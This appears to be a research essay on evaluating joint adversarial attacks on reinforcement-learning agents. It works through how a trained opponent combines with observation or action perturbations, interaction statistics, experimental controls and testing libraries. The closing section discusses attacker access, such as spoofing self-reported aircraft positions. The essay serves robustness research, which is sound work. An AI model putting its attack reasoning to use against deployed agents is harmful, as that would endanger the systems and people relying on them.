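If I is zero, the gains from the two channels add. A positive I means they reinforce each other, and a negative I means they overlap or interfere. In games without a winner, the drop in the victim's return can replace the win rate.

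These numbers are invented:

| | Ordinary opponent | Trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 20% | 45% |
| Perturbation | 35% | 75% |

The trained opponent adds 25 percentage points on its own and the perturbation adds 15, so without interaction the joint attack would win 60% of games. It wins 75%, so the interaction I is 75 − 45 − 35 + 20 = 15 points. For the blinded runner, the same formula gives 1 − 86 − 78 + 47 = −116 points.

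A joint attack can do more damage than either of its parts alone without exceeding the sum of their damage. In *SAJA*, Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025) used the gradients of cooperating agents' networks to perturb the agents' observations and actions as they chased prey. There was no opponent, but they measured all four conditions. In one test on a team of three, the return was 194.7 without an attack, 189.2 with perturbed observations, 179.3 with perturbed actions and 175.4 with both. The joint attack therefore reduced the return by 19.3, slightly less than the 20.8 obtained by adding the separate losses of 5.5 and 15.3.

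They describe the two channels as having a synergy because the joint attack did more damage than either part in 10 of 12 tests on undefended teams. But two attacks whose damage simply adds up would usually do that too, and the results fit that explanation. By the formula, the interaction is negative in seven of the tests and positive in five, and its size never exceeds about two points of return. If the reported spreads are standard deviations between episodes, every interaction is smaller than its own standard error.

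### When the opponent already wins

You Shall Not Pass is poorly suited to this test because the adversary already wins 86% of episodes, so a joint attack can add at most 14 points. Suppose a perturbation alone raised the normal blocker's win rate from 47% to a hypothetical 65%. Adding both attacks' gains to the 47% baseline would predict a joint win rate of 104%. Even if the joint attack won every episode, the interaction term, I, would be 100 − 86 − 65 + 47 = −4 points, and the channels would seem to interfere.

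Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing odds, the ratio of wins to losses. The adversary multiplies the normal blocker's odds by about 6.9, and the perturbation multiplies them by about 2.1. Applying both factors predicts a win rate of 93%, so a joint attack that won 97% would show a positive interaction on this scale. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, because the choice can reverse the conclusion.

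It's better still to choose a victim that neither attack beats easily, such as the four-legged robots in Sumo Ants. Similarly, Guo and colleagues chose a basic gradient method because they feared that stronger attacks would leave the victims with too little return to lose.

### What else the experiment has to control

An evaluation should compare the joint attack with an opponent that had the same total number of environment steps and queries. Only a few queries fit into one step of play, so most of the perturbation would have to come from a trained policy or be computed before the game. The queries used for that training or computation also count towards the total.

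The trained opponent also needs to be tested alongside random noise of the same size as the input perturbations. Noise was surprisingly strong in the SAJA tests. In all 12 tests on undefended teams, changing every observed number by the full limit in a random direction did more damage than the gradient attack on observations. In the test on the team of three described above, random changes to both observations and actions did about 90% as much damage as the joint attack.

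The kind of noise matters too. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws new noise at every step, unlike the TORCS test, but its noise is smaller on average than a perturbation at the full limit.

To learn whether joint training matters, researchers could compare three versions of the attack:

- They train the opponent and the perturbation policy separately and run them together.
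- They train the perturbation policy first, then train the opponent against the perturbed victim.
- They train both at once.

If the combination fails only when the two attacks are trained separately, the cause is that the opponent never learned to play against a perturbed victim. If training them together gives the worst results, the larger action space is a more likely cause.

Each version needs many training runs. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the ordinary opponent's win rate is known almost exactly, then five runs in each of the other three conditions give I a standard error of 11.6 points. The 15-point estimate in the invented example would then be weak evidence of an interaction. With 20 runs in each of those conditions, the standard error falls to 5.8 points.

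Tests on victims that have learned to resist one channel would be especially informative. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* warns that an agent trained to withstand perturbed observations may still fail when an attacker changes its actions. Similarly, an agent trained only against hostile opponents could fail when it receives false observations. If the second channel helps mainly by bypassing such a defence, tests on undefended victims would not reveal that benefit.

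Guo and colleagues attacked teams of three agents that had used a method based on PA-AD to train against perturbed observations. The joint attack reduced these teams' returns by 4.0% to 6.9%, compared with 2.6% to 5.4% for undefended teams of the same type. The differences are small given how much returns vary between episodes, but there is no sign that the training protected the teams.

### What the 2026 testing libraries can do

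*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) is one of two recent software libraries that would save some of the work. It works with Gymnasium and PettingZoo, which are standard collections of single-agent and multi-agent environments. It can run a tester's code before and after every step, change what an agent observes, and record the results. A researcher could probably use it to perturb the victim's observations while a trained opponent plays.

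Gross and colleagues didn't demonstrate an attack that combines an opponent's actions with input perturbations. Their example attack perturbs a single agent that drives a car up a hill. In their multi-agent examples, they change only the starting conditions, such as the column of the first disc in Connect Four. Their tool can't yet run tests in parallel, which would slow down an experiment with dozens of training runs.

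*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) provides more of the statistical tools. Its library runs observation attacks on single agents across several perturbation budgets and random seeds. The paper tests 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, with 600 episodes each. All three built-in attacks need the victim's gradients, and the paper leaves black-box attacks and multi-agent environments for future work. An opponent that has finished training is part of the victim's environment, so a researcher could build it into a single-agent game and perturb the victim's observations there. This would cover attacks trained separately but not jointly.

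Their results also show that the victim has to be competent for a measured interaction to mean much. One agent had barely learned to land a simulated spacecraft, and its average return over the range of budgets was 28% to 47% higher under attack than without one.

### Who could have both kinds of access?

Developers testing their own agents in simulation can control the opponent's actions and also perturb the agent's inputs, as in the crosswalk experiments. They can use a joint attack to find failures that depend on an unlucky combination of events, including failures no attacker could cause.

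Real attackers usually have less access. Liu and colleagues point out that an air traffic control system is well protected, and that someone who wanted to change its radar readings would have to reach the sensor or break into the communication system. They consider it more practical to fly a drone that interferes with the radar. Research on perturbations often doesn't address how an attacker would get access. Andam and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker can alter the agents' observations.

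An attacker who buys a copy of the victim can control every input while preparing the attack. Later, against someone else's copy, the attacker can control only the opponent's actions. Training with both input perturbations and the opponent's actions would then help only if it produced a better opponent.

At the other extreme, an intruder who can rewrite the whole sensor feed hardly needs an opponent, because they could show the car an empty road and wait for it to hit ordinary traffic. A joint attack is most useful to someone with limited influence over the inputs.

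Combining the two attacks is most plausible against an agent that relies on what others report about themselves. Aircraft and ships broadcast their own positions, so anyone who controls one can both move it and misreport where it is. The false reports would change only the victim's data about the attacker's own craft, which the attacker can already influence by moving. They would strengthen the attack most when the craft is somewhere dangerous and the victim needs to know it.
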